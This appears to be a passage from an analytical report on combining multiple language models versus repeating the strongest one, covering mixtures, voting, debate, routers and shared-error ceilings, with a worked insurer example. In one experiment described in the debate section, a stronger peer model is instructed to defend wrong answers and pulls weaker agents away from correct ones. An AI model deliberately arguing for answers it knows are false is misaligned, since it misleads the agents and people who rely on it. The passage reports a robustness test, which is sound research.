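On code and mathematics, all 13 mixtures did worse than one answer from the specialist. A firm that replaced its specialist with any of them would have paid for seven calls and lost accuracy. Repetition added only 0.2 points on mathematics.

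The poor results were partly due to the aggregator. The same general-purpose model blended the answers in every mixture, and it was weak at code and mathematics. When it blended repeated answers from the mathematics specialist, accuracy was 68.4%, lower than the specialist's accuracy with one answer. To blend answers, the insurer would therefore need an aggregator that is good at settling claims.

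### How much quality and diversity each contribute

To find out why repetition did so well, Li and colleagues made about 70 sets of six answers for each test. They varied which models wrote the answers and how much randomness each model used. Then they fitted the equation

t = αq + βd + γ,

where t is the accuracy of the blended answer, q is the average accuracy of the six proposers and d is the diversity of their answers. They measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains. Six identical answers score 1, and six with nothing in common score 6.

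Accuracy and diversity have different units, so Li and colleagues made their coefficients comparable by standardizing both, subtracting the mean from each value and dividing by the standard deviation. The coefficient α is then how many percentage points blended accuracy rises when the proposers' quality rises by one standard deviation and diversity stays the same. The coefficient β is the corresponding figure for a rise in diversity when quality stays the same.

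| Test | Quality (α) | Diversity (β) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 2.56 | 1.84 | 77% |
| Code | 4.55 | 1.42 | 69% |
| Mathematics | 4.72 | 2.84 | 76% |

Diversity helped on all three tests, but quality helped more, by a factor of 1.4 on general knowledge and 3.2 on code. Repeating the best model gives up some diversity for the highest quality available, which was usually a good trade among these models.

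A firm can't use the coefficients to work out how much accuracy to give up for diversity, because they are measured in standard deviations, which depend on the sets of answers the researchers tested. On mathematics, one standard deviation of diversity was worth 0.6 standard deviations of quality. That much extra diversity would make up for 3 points of lost accuracy if the standard deviation of quality was 5 points, but only 1.2 if it was 2 points. The quality coefficient would also shrink if the models were all about equally good, because quality would vary little. The leading commercial models are closer to equal than the six in the original mixture were.

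The average may also be the wrong measure of quality. On general knowledge and code, the equation fitted better when Li and colleagues gave the stronger proposers more weight, which suggests the aggregator relied less on the weaker answers. On mathematics, where the aggregator was much weaker than the specialist, the extra weight didn't improve the fit.

### Where mixing won

Li and colleagues also built a task to favour mixing. They combined the three tests in equal parts, so no model was the best at everything, and assumed that the system couldn't tell which test a question came from. The coding model had the best average of the three, and repeating it six times scored 59.69%. Two of the 13 mixtures beat that, by 0.17 and 0.35 points, and the other 11 did worse.

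Knowing the type of question helped far more. A system that repeated the right specialist for each test averaged 63.81%, 4.1 points more than one that repeated the coding model throughout. Companies that already choose a model for each type of task, like Upwork and Adobe, have this information.

Mixing looks better when the models are equally strong. With one answer each, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B scored 66.4% and 66.2% on general knowledge. Blending six answers from Llama scored 71.3% and six from Qwen 69.0%, while blending three from each scored 70.7%. Repeating Llama was best, but nobody could have predicted that from the single-answer scores. A firm that picked one of the two models at random and repeated it would have averaged about 70.1%, slightly less than the mixture.

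In another test, Li and colleagues blended 30 answers from Qwen in stages and then added a second model. Adding Llama, which was as good as Qwen, raised accuracy by about 2 points. Adding the coding model, which was about 5 points weaker on these questions, lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points. Adding more Qwen answers had sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, so the gain from Llama probably wasn't just due to having more answers.

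Two results are too few to establish the break-even gap. A straight line between them would put it at about 3 points, the same as the gap between the insurer's models, but a 3-point gap means a larger proportional increase in mistakes when accuracy is high. The coding model, which did harm, made 16% more mistakes than Qwen. The insurer's 92% model makes 60% more mistakes than its 95% model, so by that measure it is a weaker partner than the coding model.

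### Choosing an answer instead of blending them

*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) argues that the value of mixing models depends on how the system produces its final answer. Blending the answers can spoil an excellent one with mediocre ones. If a judge instead reads all the answers and keeps the best, the system needs only one excellent answer.

They measure how good such a selector is on a scale from 0 to 1. Let M be the average quality of the team's answers, and let O be the quality an oracle would achieve by always choosing the best one. A selector of quality s gives

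Q = M + s(O − M).

At s = 0 it does no better than a random choice, and at s = 1 it matches the oracle. If B is the quality of the best single model, the team beats that model only when s is greater than

s* = (B − M) / (O − M).

The top of the fraction is what the team loses by including weaker members, and the bottom is the most that good selection could win back. This table applies the formula to the insurer's 95% model and two weaker ones:

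| Accuracy of the other two models | s* if all three fail on 4% of claims | s* if all three fail on 2% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 92% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 85% | 0.87 | 0.69 |

Suppose two models are each right 92% of the time and both fail on 4% of questions. Choosing between their answers at random is right 93% of the time, and an oracle that picks the correct answer whenever either model gives it is right 96% of the time. A selector has to close two points of that three-point gap to match the 95% model. The vote in the previous section, which was right 95.8% of the time under similar assumptions, would close 93% of the gap.

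The formula assumes that repeating the best model doesn't improve accuracy. Li and colleagues found that it often does, and any such gain raises the threshold. If combining three answers from the insurer's best model gave the right answer 95.5% of the time, the threshold for the 92% models would rise from 0.67 to 0.83.

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea on 42 tasks, including debugging software, writing fiction and advising on hospital triage. They compared each team's final answer with a single answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus, so a win rate of 50% means the team did no better than Opus answering once.

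| Team | How it reached an answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges chose | 81% | 61% |
| Opus three times | Judges chose | 51% | 50% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Judges chose | 93% | 73% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members voted | 50% | 51% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet blended | 18% | 31% |

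The scores from the two independent models are a better guide, because the original judges also chose the winning answers, so their scores partly measured whether they agreed with themselves. With the independent models scoring, the mixed team's lead over an even result fell from 31 points to 11, though choosing an answer still did much better than blending them.

However, the experiment can't show that mixing beats the strongest model, because it compared mixing only with Opus. If GPT-5.4 wrote the best answer to most of these tasks, a selector that always chose it would have scored well, and a firm could have got the same answers by using GPT-5.4 alone. Maryanskyy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not make this comparison.

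They also did not repeat the arrangement that performed best for Li and colleagues, since they never blended several answers from Opus. Sonnet, a cheaper model than Opus, wrote all the blended answers, so some of the losses may reflect its writing rather than blending in general. They call their explanation of the earlier results a hypothesis.

Some of the earlier results fit the threshold badly. Li and colleagues also had the aggregator choose the answer most consistent with the others, instead of writing a new one. On AlpacaEval, choosing scored 60.2 with one model repeated and 53.8 with the mixture, while blending scored 65.7 and 59.1. Choosing did worse than blending, and repetition beat mixing with both methods. Perhaps the most consistent answer is often not the best, which would make this a poor selector. But the threshold can explain almost any result if researchers infer a selector's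 quality from how well the team did, and Maryanskyy and colleagues did not measure that quality directly.

The vote may have failed because the tasks were open-ended. Two good short stories, for example, have little in common. Each agent in this experiment voted for the answer it thought best, and if all three chose their own, the system broke the tie at random. Voting is better suited to the insurer's claims, because agents that settle a claim correctly give the same answer. The insurer can also measure a selector directly, by checking how often it picks a correct answer on old claims where at least one of the candidate answers is correct.

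The team with Haiku, a cheaper and weaker model, did best and cost 60% less than the team with GPT-5.4. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that one poor answer makes the best one easier to recognise. They had not planned this comparison, though, and replacing GPT-5.4 with Haiku also meant that two of the team's three models came from Anthropic, so the cause is uncertain.

### What a stronger model adds to a debate

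In a debate, the agents read each other's answers and revise their own. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debates between different models improve reasoning or just pass on the strongest member's answers. Two agents, the receivers, used one model, and a third, the peer, used another. They answered mathematics questions independently, then revised their answers four times. The researchers measured how much the receivers improved after the first exchange, compared with a debate among three copies of the receivers' model.

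They found that the gain is roughly proportional to how much more accurate the peer is than the receivers, multiplied by the chance that a receiver with a wrong answer accepts the peer's correct one. If the peer is no more accurate than the receivers, the formula predicts no gain.

| Receivers | Peer | Peer's advantage (points) | Chance of accepting a correct answer | Product | Actual gain (points) |
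|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-7B | −9.7 | 15% | 0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | −4.8 | 37% | 0 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | −3.5 | 33% | 0 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.5 | 83% | 2.9 | +4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | +4.3 | 83% | 3.6 | +4.8 |
| Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | +4.8 | 79% | 3.8 | +3.6 |
| Qwen-72B | GPT-OSS-120B | +14.7 | 63% | 9.3 | +11.1 |
| Llama-1B | Gemma-2B | +23.3 | 18% | 4.2 | +5.0 |
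| Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | +36.0 | 71% | 25.6 | +28.2 |

The number in most of the model names is the parameter count in billions, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The average gain was 0.49 points in the three pairings where the peer had no advantage and 9.58 points in the other six. One pairing accounts for almost half of the total gain across those six, and without it their average is 5.9 points.

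The formula explains 99.5% of the variation in gains, but Nilayam and colleagues warn that the fit is partly built in. If the peer is right on every question the receivers get right, and on some others, its advantage is exactly the share of questions on which it is right and they are wrong. Multiplying that by the share of those answers the receivers accept gives the share of answers corrected, so the formula would be true almost by definition. The peer's advantage alone explains 99.3% of the variation when the Llama-1B pairing, which used only 100 questions, is excluded.

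In a better test, Nilayam and colleagues paired receivers running on Qwen-7B with two different peers. They measured how readily the receivers accepted correct answers from one peer, and used this to predict the gain with the other. They predicted a gain of 15.1 points with GPT-OSS-120B and measured 16.9, and predicted 6.6 with Gemma-3-12B and measured 7.9.

They also tried a weaker peer, Qwen-7B, on questions that require several facts. It was 10.8 points less accurate than the two Gemma receivers. When the receivers were wrong and Qwen-7B was right, they still accepted its answer 62.5% of the time. But its wrong answers misled them about as often as its correct ones helped, so the net gain was 1.2 points, well within the margin of error.

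### Whether the debate beats its best member

All these gains are relative to the receivers' own model. A firm that can buy the peer's model would also want to know whether the debate beats using that model alone. Nilayam and colleagues had full records for five pairings, and the majority answer never beat the peer's best accuracy within the same debate. Some correct answers went unused in every pairing. An oracle that picked the correct answer whenever a model gave one would have scored 4.7 to 23 percentage points higher than the majority.

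The peer was reading the other agents' answers too, however, and sometimes learned from them. GPT-4.1 reached 82.7% beside two agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 75.9% when it debated only copies of itself. So the table compares each mixed debate with the stronger of its two models working without the other:

| Receivers | Peer | Mixed debate | Stronger model without the other |
|---|---|---|---|
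| Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| Llama-1B | Gemma-2B | 48.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 81.6% |

Mixing lowered accuracy by 8 and 13 points where one model was much weaker, and may have raised it by about a point where the two were close. The gains are too small to rely on, because each figure comes from the best round, which the researchers could identify only afterwards. But the pattern matches what Li and colleagues found when they added an equal model and then a weaker one.

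Across nine pairings in which the peer was the stronger model, five rounds of debate also used between 41 and 87 times as many tokens as one answer from the peer. Even the best round beat that answer in only three of the nine pairings.

A mixed debate can spread a fault in a firm's strongest model instead of protecting the firm from it. Nilayam and colleagues instructed one model, the peer, to defend a wrong answer. When the peer was stronger than the models it debated, they abandoned correct answers more often than in a debate among copies of themselves, by an average of 10.2 percentage points. When the peer was weaker, the increase was only 0.4 points. Qwen-7B finished 21.4 points above its usual accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B as an honest peer, and 6.2 points below it when GPT-OSS-120B argued for wrong answers.

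An ordinary fault would probably do less damage, because this peer had the right answer and was instructed to argue against it. Still, if the insurer's weaker agents defer to the strongest one, they will also adopt some of its mistakes. They would protect better against those mistakes if they settled their claims separately.

Varying the agents within one model didn't help either. Nilayam and colleagues gave three agents on Gemma-3-12B different instructions and different amounts of randomness. At the start, at least one of the three was right on 70.0% of questions, up from 67.8% with identical settings. But each agent's own accuracy fell from 67.8% to 60.3%, and the majority answer was never right on more than 63.7% of questions, compared with 67.9% with identical settings.

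### Choosing models that complement each other

The mixtures discussed so far used a given set of models. In *Which Models Work Well Together?*, Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose teams of three from 11 open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored all 11 on practice questions and looked for accurate teams whose members made mistakes on different questions and assigned different probabilities to the answer options. They mention a related method by Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu that uses information theory to choose teams.

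Teng and colleagues still chose the teams mainly for accuracy. After standardizing the three measures, they gave accuracy a weight of 1, differences in errors 0.13 and differences in probabilities 0.05. They then tested the teams on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, using six of them to check whether the measures of difference carried over to new material.

| | Seven main tests | Six further tests |
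|---|---|---|
| Best single model for each test | 72.6% | 64.5% |
| Vote among three answers from the best model | 71.9% | 64.5% |
| Three most accurate models | 74.7% | 66.4% |
| Three models chosen for accuracy and difference | 75.5% | 66.7% |

Here mixing models beat both a single answer from the best model and a vote among three answers from that model. The chosen team beat the best single model on all 13 tests, even though the comparison used whichever single model turned out best. Its lead averaged 3.0 points on the main tests. Taking the three most accurate models would have gained 2.2 of those points, and choosing models for their differences added the other 0.8. On the further tests, the lead was 2.3 points, and choosing for difference contributed only 0.3 of that.

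Both methods picked the same team on four of the seven main tests. On the other three, swapping one member raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points. On a test of common sense, for instance, Teng and colleagues replaced InternLM3 with GLM-4, which was 1.5 points less accurate alone but made the team 2.4 points more accurate. So a firm can sometimes gain accuracy by choosing a weaker model that makes different mistakes, as long as it is only slightly weaker.

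Mixing may have done better here than for Li and colleagues because the candidates were evenly matched. The top four averaged between 69.9% and 71.2% on the main tests. The teams in the table also had a trained combiner, which learned from about a thousand practice questions how much weight to give each member. When Teng and colleagues averaged the members' probabilities instead, the team's lead on the further tests shrank to half a point. On a set of Chinese exam questions, averaging three models scored 80.2%, InternLM3 alone scored 84.1%, and the trained combiner scored 86.0% with the same three models.

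A single larger model sometimes outscored a well-chosen team of small ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 79.1% on the main tests, 3.6 points more than the best team. On the further tests, it scored only 60.2%, compared with the team's 66.7%. But every model had to answer with a single letter and no working, which is a poor way to use a model on the mathematics questions in the further tests.

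### Testing the choice on current models

Much of this evidence comes from small or old models. Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the models closest to the current frontier, including GPT-5.4, but OpenAI had replaced it as its flagship by July 2026. Their results suggest that blending different models can do harm even when the models are strong, and that choosing among repeated answers from a strong model may gain nothing. The results don't show whether blending repeated answers from one strong model would still beat blending different models. Nilayam and colleagues included two commercial models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The evidence that choosing complementary teams helps comes entirely from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

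Newer models could strengthen the case for either mixing models or repeating the best one. The leading developers' models are close in accuracy, which favours mixing. But a model that is right 95% of the time leaves little for the others to correct. The next section covers how often different models fail together, including a study of 67 models that compares mixed and repeated teams at matched quality.

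The insurer can use old claims to find out whether mixing models or repeating the best one works better for its own work. It should compare one answer from its strongest model, three answers from that model, and one answer from each of three models. It should use the same rule to turn each set of three answers into a final answer. Otherwise, it can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of mixing.

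If exactly one of the two teams is right on 3% of claims, the insurer needs about 10,000 claims to detect an advantage of 0.35 percentage points, the most that mixing gained on the task built to favour it. At 100,000 claims a day and $10 a mistake, that advantage would be worth $3,500 a day. Both teams need three answers per claim, so the insurer would choose the mixture if using it raised the price of those answers by less than $3,500 a day.

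## How often different models fail together

A second model can correct the insurer's strongest model only on claims where the strongest is wrong and the second is right. If the errors of the insurer's 95% and 92% accurate models were independent, both would be wrong on 0.4% of claims, and the second model would be right on 92% of the claims the first got wrong. If their errors overlapped completely, it would be right on none of them. Most measurements of real models fall between these extremes.

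### Wrong in the same way

Kim and colleagues found the 60% agreement between wrong models in data from a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They also studied a leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In a third test, they had 20 models rate how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

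When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time. That is lower than the 60% on Stanford's leaderboard, but most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options, so models picking wrong answers at random would have matched only 13% of the time. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Stanford's leaderboard.

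Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because people and models are both more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. But that can't explain why Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A firm that bought both for diversity would have gained little of it, because the models were nearly the same.

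Different models also make the same errors in more specialised work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### How much another company's model helps

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to its agreement on wrong answers when the other features stay the same. For Stanford's leaderboard, their equation gives these figures:

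| Pair of models | Agreement when both are wrong |
|---|---|
| Both less accurate than average, different companies | 52% |
| Both of average accuracy, different companies | 60% |
| Both of average accuracy, same company | 62% |
| Both more accurate than average, different companies | 74% |
| Both more accurate than average, same company | 76% |

Choosing two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, instead of two average ones, raises agreement by about 14 points. Buying from a different company lowers it by 2 points. Accuracy mattered less on Hugging Face, where it raised agreement from 40% to 45%. Sharing a company added 7 points there, and sharing a base architecture added 8.

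Part of the link between accuracy and shared errors may come from the tests themselves. If the answer key is wrong and two good models both give the right answer, the test counts this as a shared error. Kim and colleagues also point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may give these more often. Their regressions leave between two fifths and two thirds of the variation unexplained, so a firm can't use two models' makers and accuracy scores to work out how much their errors overlap.

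*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured similarity differently, using the probability each model gave to every answer option. According to Kim and colleagues, it also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But both studies used models that are now at least two generations old.

Chen measured the correlation between the errors of 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation is 0 if two models' errors are independent and 1 if the two models are wrong on exactly the same questions. On a mix of fairly easy tests, it averaged 0.53 for pairs from the same company and 0.46 for pairs from different companies. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested leading models on judging which of two answers was better.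 The correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

For two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ and correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

The table applies this to the insurer's 100,000 claims a day. Its last row uses the correlation of 0.80 that Chen found between repeated answers from one model.

| Second answer comes from | Correlation | Both wrong | Only the first wrong |
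|---|---|---|---|
| A 92% model with independent errors | 0 | 400 | 4,600 |
| A 92% model from another company | 0.46 | 3,100 | 1,900 |
| A 92% model from the same company | 0.53 | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| The 95% model, asked again | 0.80 | 4,050 | 950 |

Asking any other model gives the insurer a more independent answer than asking the same model again. If the insurer buys that model from another company, there are about 400 more claims a day on which it could correct a mistake. These correlations come from academic tests, and the insurer's own could be quite different. They also don't measure outages, against which a second company offers much better protection.

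The correlation between models' errors varies a great deal with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is inevitable because an unlikely event surprises every forecaster, but the lower figure for people suggests that such events don't fully explain the correlation between models.

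By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored the fidelity of models' responses on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two best models, Claude and Gemini. The weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. Fidelity isn't the same as correctness, but this is some evidence that the best models don't fail together on everything.

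### Models that check other models

The judges that Kim and colleagues tested scored weaker models too high. They also scored stronger models too low, because a judge marked a correct answer wrong whenever it had got the question wrong itself.

Suppose each of the insurer's two models grades the other on claims that the insurer must either approve or reject. At a correlation of 0.46, both are right on 90.1% of claims and both are wrong on 3.1%. Two wrong answers always match because there are only two possible outcomes, so the models agree on 93.2% of claims. Each therefore gives the other a score of 93.2%, and the insurer can't tell from the scores which is better. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each pair of judge and model against known correct answers.

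Overlap also makes a checker less useful. If the 92% model checks the 95% model by judging each claim afresh, it approves 3.1 of the 5 mistakes in every hundred claims. It flags the other 1.9 along with 4.9 correct claims, so staff must review 6.8 claims to correct 1.9 mistakes. With independent errors, it would have caught 4.6 of the 5 mistakes. A checker that reads the first model's reasoning might do better, or the reasoning might lead it to approve more mistakes.

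Adding more leading models as judges helps less than their number suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, six leading judges had an average correlation of 0.44 on RewardBench, a test for models that judge answers. They were therefore equivalent to about 6/(1 + 5 × 0.44), or 1.9, independent judges. A leading model and an open one had a correlation of only 0.07, but the leading judges were more accurate. Most of that advantage disappeared on a second set of answers, PKU-SafeRLHF. A firm with similar work could mix in open judges and lose little accuracy.

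### A ceiling on what several models can do

A firm deciding whether to use several models needs to know their co-failure rate, β, the share of tasks they all get wrong, because a system that returns one of their answers can't be right more often than 1 − β. This limit applies to routers, to votes, and to cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and passes the task to a stronger one when its confidence is low.

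Blending can exceed the limit in principle, because the aggregator might write a correct answer that no model gave. In a debate, agents can also reach a new answer after reading each other's, so the limit applies only to their final answers.

If the best model has accuracy a, the most that several models can add is

(1 − β) − a.

On Chen's mix of easier tests, the best of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 92.3%. All 15 were wrong on 3.3% of questions, so choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would have scored 96.7%, a gain of 4.4 points. On MMLU-Pro, the best model scored 85.0% and all 15 were wrong on 3.0% of questions, so the possible gain was 12 points.

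Chen then tried four routers on the easier mix and found that they captured almost none of the 4.4 points:

- A simple router that learned from the words in each question scored 90.6% on new questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model on the same questions. That was 9% of the possible gain, and the margin of error included zero.
- A more elaborate router, which predicted whether each model would be right, did slightly worse than the best single model.
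- A router trained to pick the best model directly lost more accuracy than perfect selection would have gained.
- GPT-5-mini, given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best single model and so gained nothing.

Chen's explanation is that when leading models disagree, a question's wording gives little indication of which one will be right. Routers can still save money by sending easy work to cheap models. Insurance claims may also contain clearer clues than general test questions.

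Chen tested voting in all 455 possible teams of three from the 15 models. On average, the vote was 2 points less accurate than the team's best member on the easier mix and 10 points less accurate on MMLU-Pro. For 98.4% of the questions on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote among all 15 scored only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

The insurer can use the ceiling to rule out a bad investment before building anything. Suppose three models are all wrong on 40 of 1,000 old claims, and the best one is right on 95% of them. The estimated ceiling is 96%, a gain of 1 point. Allowing for luck in the sample, the insurer can be 95% confident that β is at least 3%, so the gain is at most 2 points. A 2-point gain would save $20,000 a day at $10 a mistake. A vote needs 200,000 extra answers a day, so it can't pay for itself if each answer costs more than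 10 cents. If answers cost less, the insurer still has to test whether a vote comes close to the ceiling.

### Why comparing pairs isn't enough

It may seem that a firm could work out β from the correlation between each pair of models. Chen uses a classical result from statistics to show that this is impossible with three or more. In this table, each model is wrong on half the tasks, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, exactly as if their errors were independent:

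| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First set:** Model A | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Model B | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Model C | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| **Second set:** Model A | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model B | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Model C | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

In the first set, at least one model is right on each task, so β is zero. In the second, all three are wrong on task 1, so β is 25%. The accuracy figures and pairwise correlations alone wouldn't distinguish the two sets.

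A lower β doesn't guarantee a better vote either. If wrong answers match, a vote in the first set is right only on task 1, while a vote in the second is right on the other three tasks. The first set would suit a firm with an excellent selector, and the second a firm that can only count votes.

Pairwise correlations also tend to make large groups of models look safer than they are. Suppose every model gets the same 3% of questions wrong and makes independent mistakes on 5% of the rest. With m models, the co-failure rate is

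β = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05ᵐ.

In this example, one model is wrong on 7.9% of questions, and two models are both wrong on 3.2%. Adding more models cannot bring the share that all of them get wrong below 3%, so the second model provides nearly all the protection that diversity can offer.

Chen found a similar pattern in 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics questions, about two and a half times the 2.1% that a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted. The predictions were accurate for pairs and got worse as the group grew. In an earlier version of the analysis, the gap was 32-fold, but Chen traced most of that to using the wrong kind of correlation.

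### Questions that every model gets wrong

The co-failure rate varies with the task and with the form of the answer:

| Task | Models | Questions | All wrong | β | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% | up to 3% |
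| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The two science rows use questions from the same test. When models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%, counting only the models and questions common to both versions. Some questions also became too hard for any model to answer.

One reason is that models can guess on multiple-choice tests. If 15 models guessed independently and at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. An oracle counts these lucky guesses as correct, so multiple-choice tests can greatly exaggerate what a group of models could achieve together. Guessing may explain part of the 98.4% on Colombian law.

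The free-response figure is uncertain for other reasons. A panel of five models graded the answers by majority vote. β would have been 3.8% if one judge had been enough to mark an answer correct, and 24.1% if all five had been needed. The free-response test also used fewer models, which makes it more likely that all of them will be wrong. But Chen left out questions that some models failed to answer, which were harder, so the true rate could be higher.

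All these results come from a preprint by a single author, Chen, who works at the company KAIKAKU. Each co-failure rate is based on 5 to 17 shared failures. The group of 67 excludes model versions that reason at length before answering, which firms often use for difficult work. Chen has released the data and code, so others can check the calculations.

Joint failure can be far more common in specialised work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. All nine failed together on 42.1% of the decisions. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 34.2%. MiniMax M2.7 was the most useful second model and was right on another 11.2%. GPT-5.5 added 5.3 points as the third, and the other six added only 7.2 points between them.

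MiniMax M2.7 was the best model to pair with Claude, the top-ranked model, even though it ranked only fifth on the questions drawn from treatment guidelines. But a hospital would gain the 11.2 points only if it knew when to trust MiniMax M2.7's answer over Claude's.

The scoring was strict, which probably explains some of the joint failures. For 419 of the decisions, an answer counted as correct only if it matched what the doctors in a published case had prescribed, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. All nine models failed on 66.4% of these decisions. They all failed on 35.7% of the 1,586 decisions based on guidelines, which is still too many for a hospital to fix the problem by adding models.

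### Mixed and repeated teams of similar quality

Li and colleagues found that combining repeated answers from the best model usually beat mixing its answers with those of weaker models. Chen tried to separate diversity from quality by choosing six models with similar scores on MMLU-Pro. The different models' errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for errors in repeated answers from the best of the six.

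With three answers each, the mixed team was on average 2.7 points more accurate than the repeated one. Chen divided the answers into samples in 60 ways, and the mixed team was more accurate every time, by 1 to 5 points. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more correlated, it led by 2 points, which could have been chance.

The six models' accuracy ranged from 74% to 86.5%, so the mixed team won despite including some weaker members. This supports mixing, but processing the answers another way gave a smaller lead that wasn't statistically significant. Chen's abstract states the result without qualification, but the body of the paper says that one setting supports it but doesn't establish it.

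### What a perfect selector could gain

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) see much more to gain from combining models. In *The Capability Frontier*, they estimate that existing models could make 82% fewer errors than benchmarks suggest. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 tests and calculated what an oracle choosing among the models' answers could achieve. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that sells model routing.

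| Method | Average accuracy | Average reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model for each test | 82.4% | – |
| Always choosing the model most likely to be right | 88.8% | 54% |
| One answer from every model, then a perfect judge | 91.7% | 66% |
| Ten answers from every model, then a perfect judge | 95.2% | 82% |

The last column makes the gains look larger than they are, because it averages the percentage reduction in errors from each test. A rise in accuracy from 94% to 99% counts as an 83% reduction, while a rise from 41% to 49% counts as 14%. In the second row, average accuracy rises by 6.4 points, which removes 36% of all errors. The gain in the last row removes 73% of them.

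The researchers did correct for another source of exaggeration, which is luck in the top score. Suppose 21 models each have an even chance of answering a question correctly. If each tries ten times, the luckiest will typically be right about eight times. Someone who chose that model would expect 80% accuracy next time but get 50% on average. The correction lowered the average estimate in the second row from 89.4% to 88.8%, and the estimate for one programming test from 53.6% to 49.1%.

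To achieve the 54% reduction, a firm would need a router that knew each model's true chance of success on every question. Chen's attempts suggest that such a router is hard to build. The 82% requires a judge that never makes a mistake and costs nothing. It also requires 210 answers to each question, which raised the average cost 55-fold, from 17 cents to $9.34. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is imaginary and suggest that a firm could save money by stopping at the first correct answer.

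Programmers come closest to having a perfect judge, because they can run a program and see whether it passes its tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, accuracy could rise from 40.8% to 57.4% if every model tried each task once and a perfect judge chose among the results. The insurer has no comparable test for a new claim. If it could tell automatically whether an answer was right, it would have little need for a second model.

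Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*, make a related argument about the limits of single models. They measured how well 71 open models predicted a set of texts. The score, called loss, is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. For a group of models, they took the lowest loss any member achieved on each text. They fitted the results to the equation

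L = A/P^α + L∞,

where P is the total number of parameters and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large P became. This floor was 2.21 for single models and 1.25 for groups of up to 71.

The figures for pairs are the relevant ones for a firm that buys only one extra model. The floor was 2.23 for two models from the same family, slightly worse than for single models, and 2.04 for two from different families. Choosing a different family therefore helped, but much less than one would expect from the result for large groups.

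Lu and colleagues say that nobody can build their oracle. It chooses the best model for each text after seeing the words the models had to predict, which a working system doesn't have. Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into more correct answers. Their result and Martian's both show that different models have learned different things, but a firm still needs a way to tell which one to trust.

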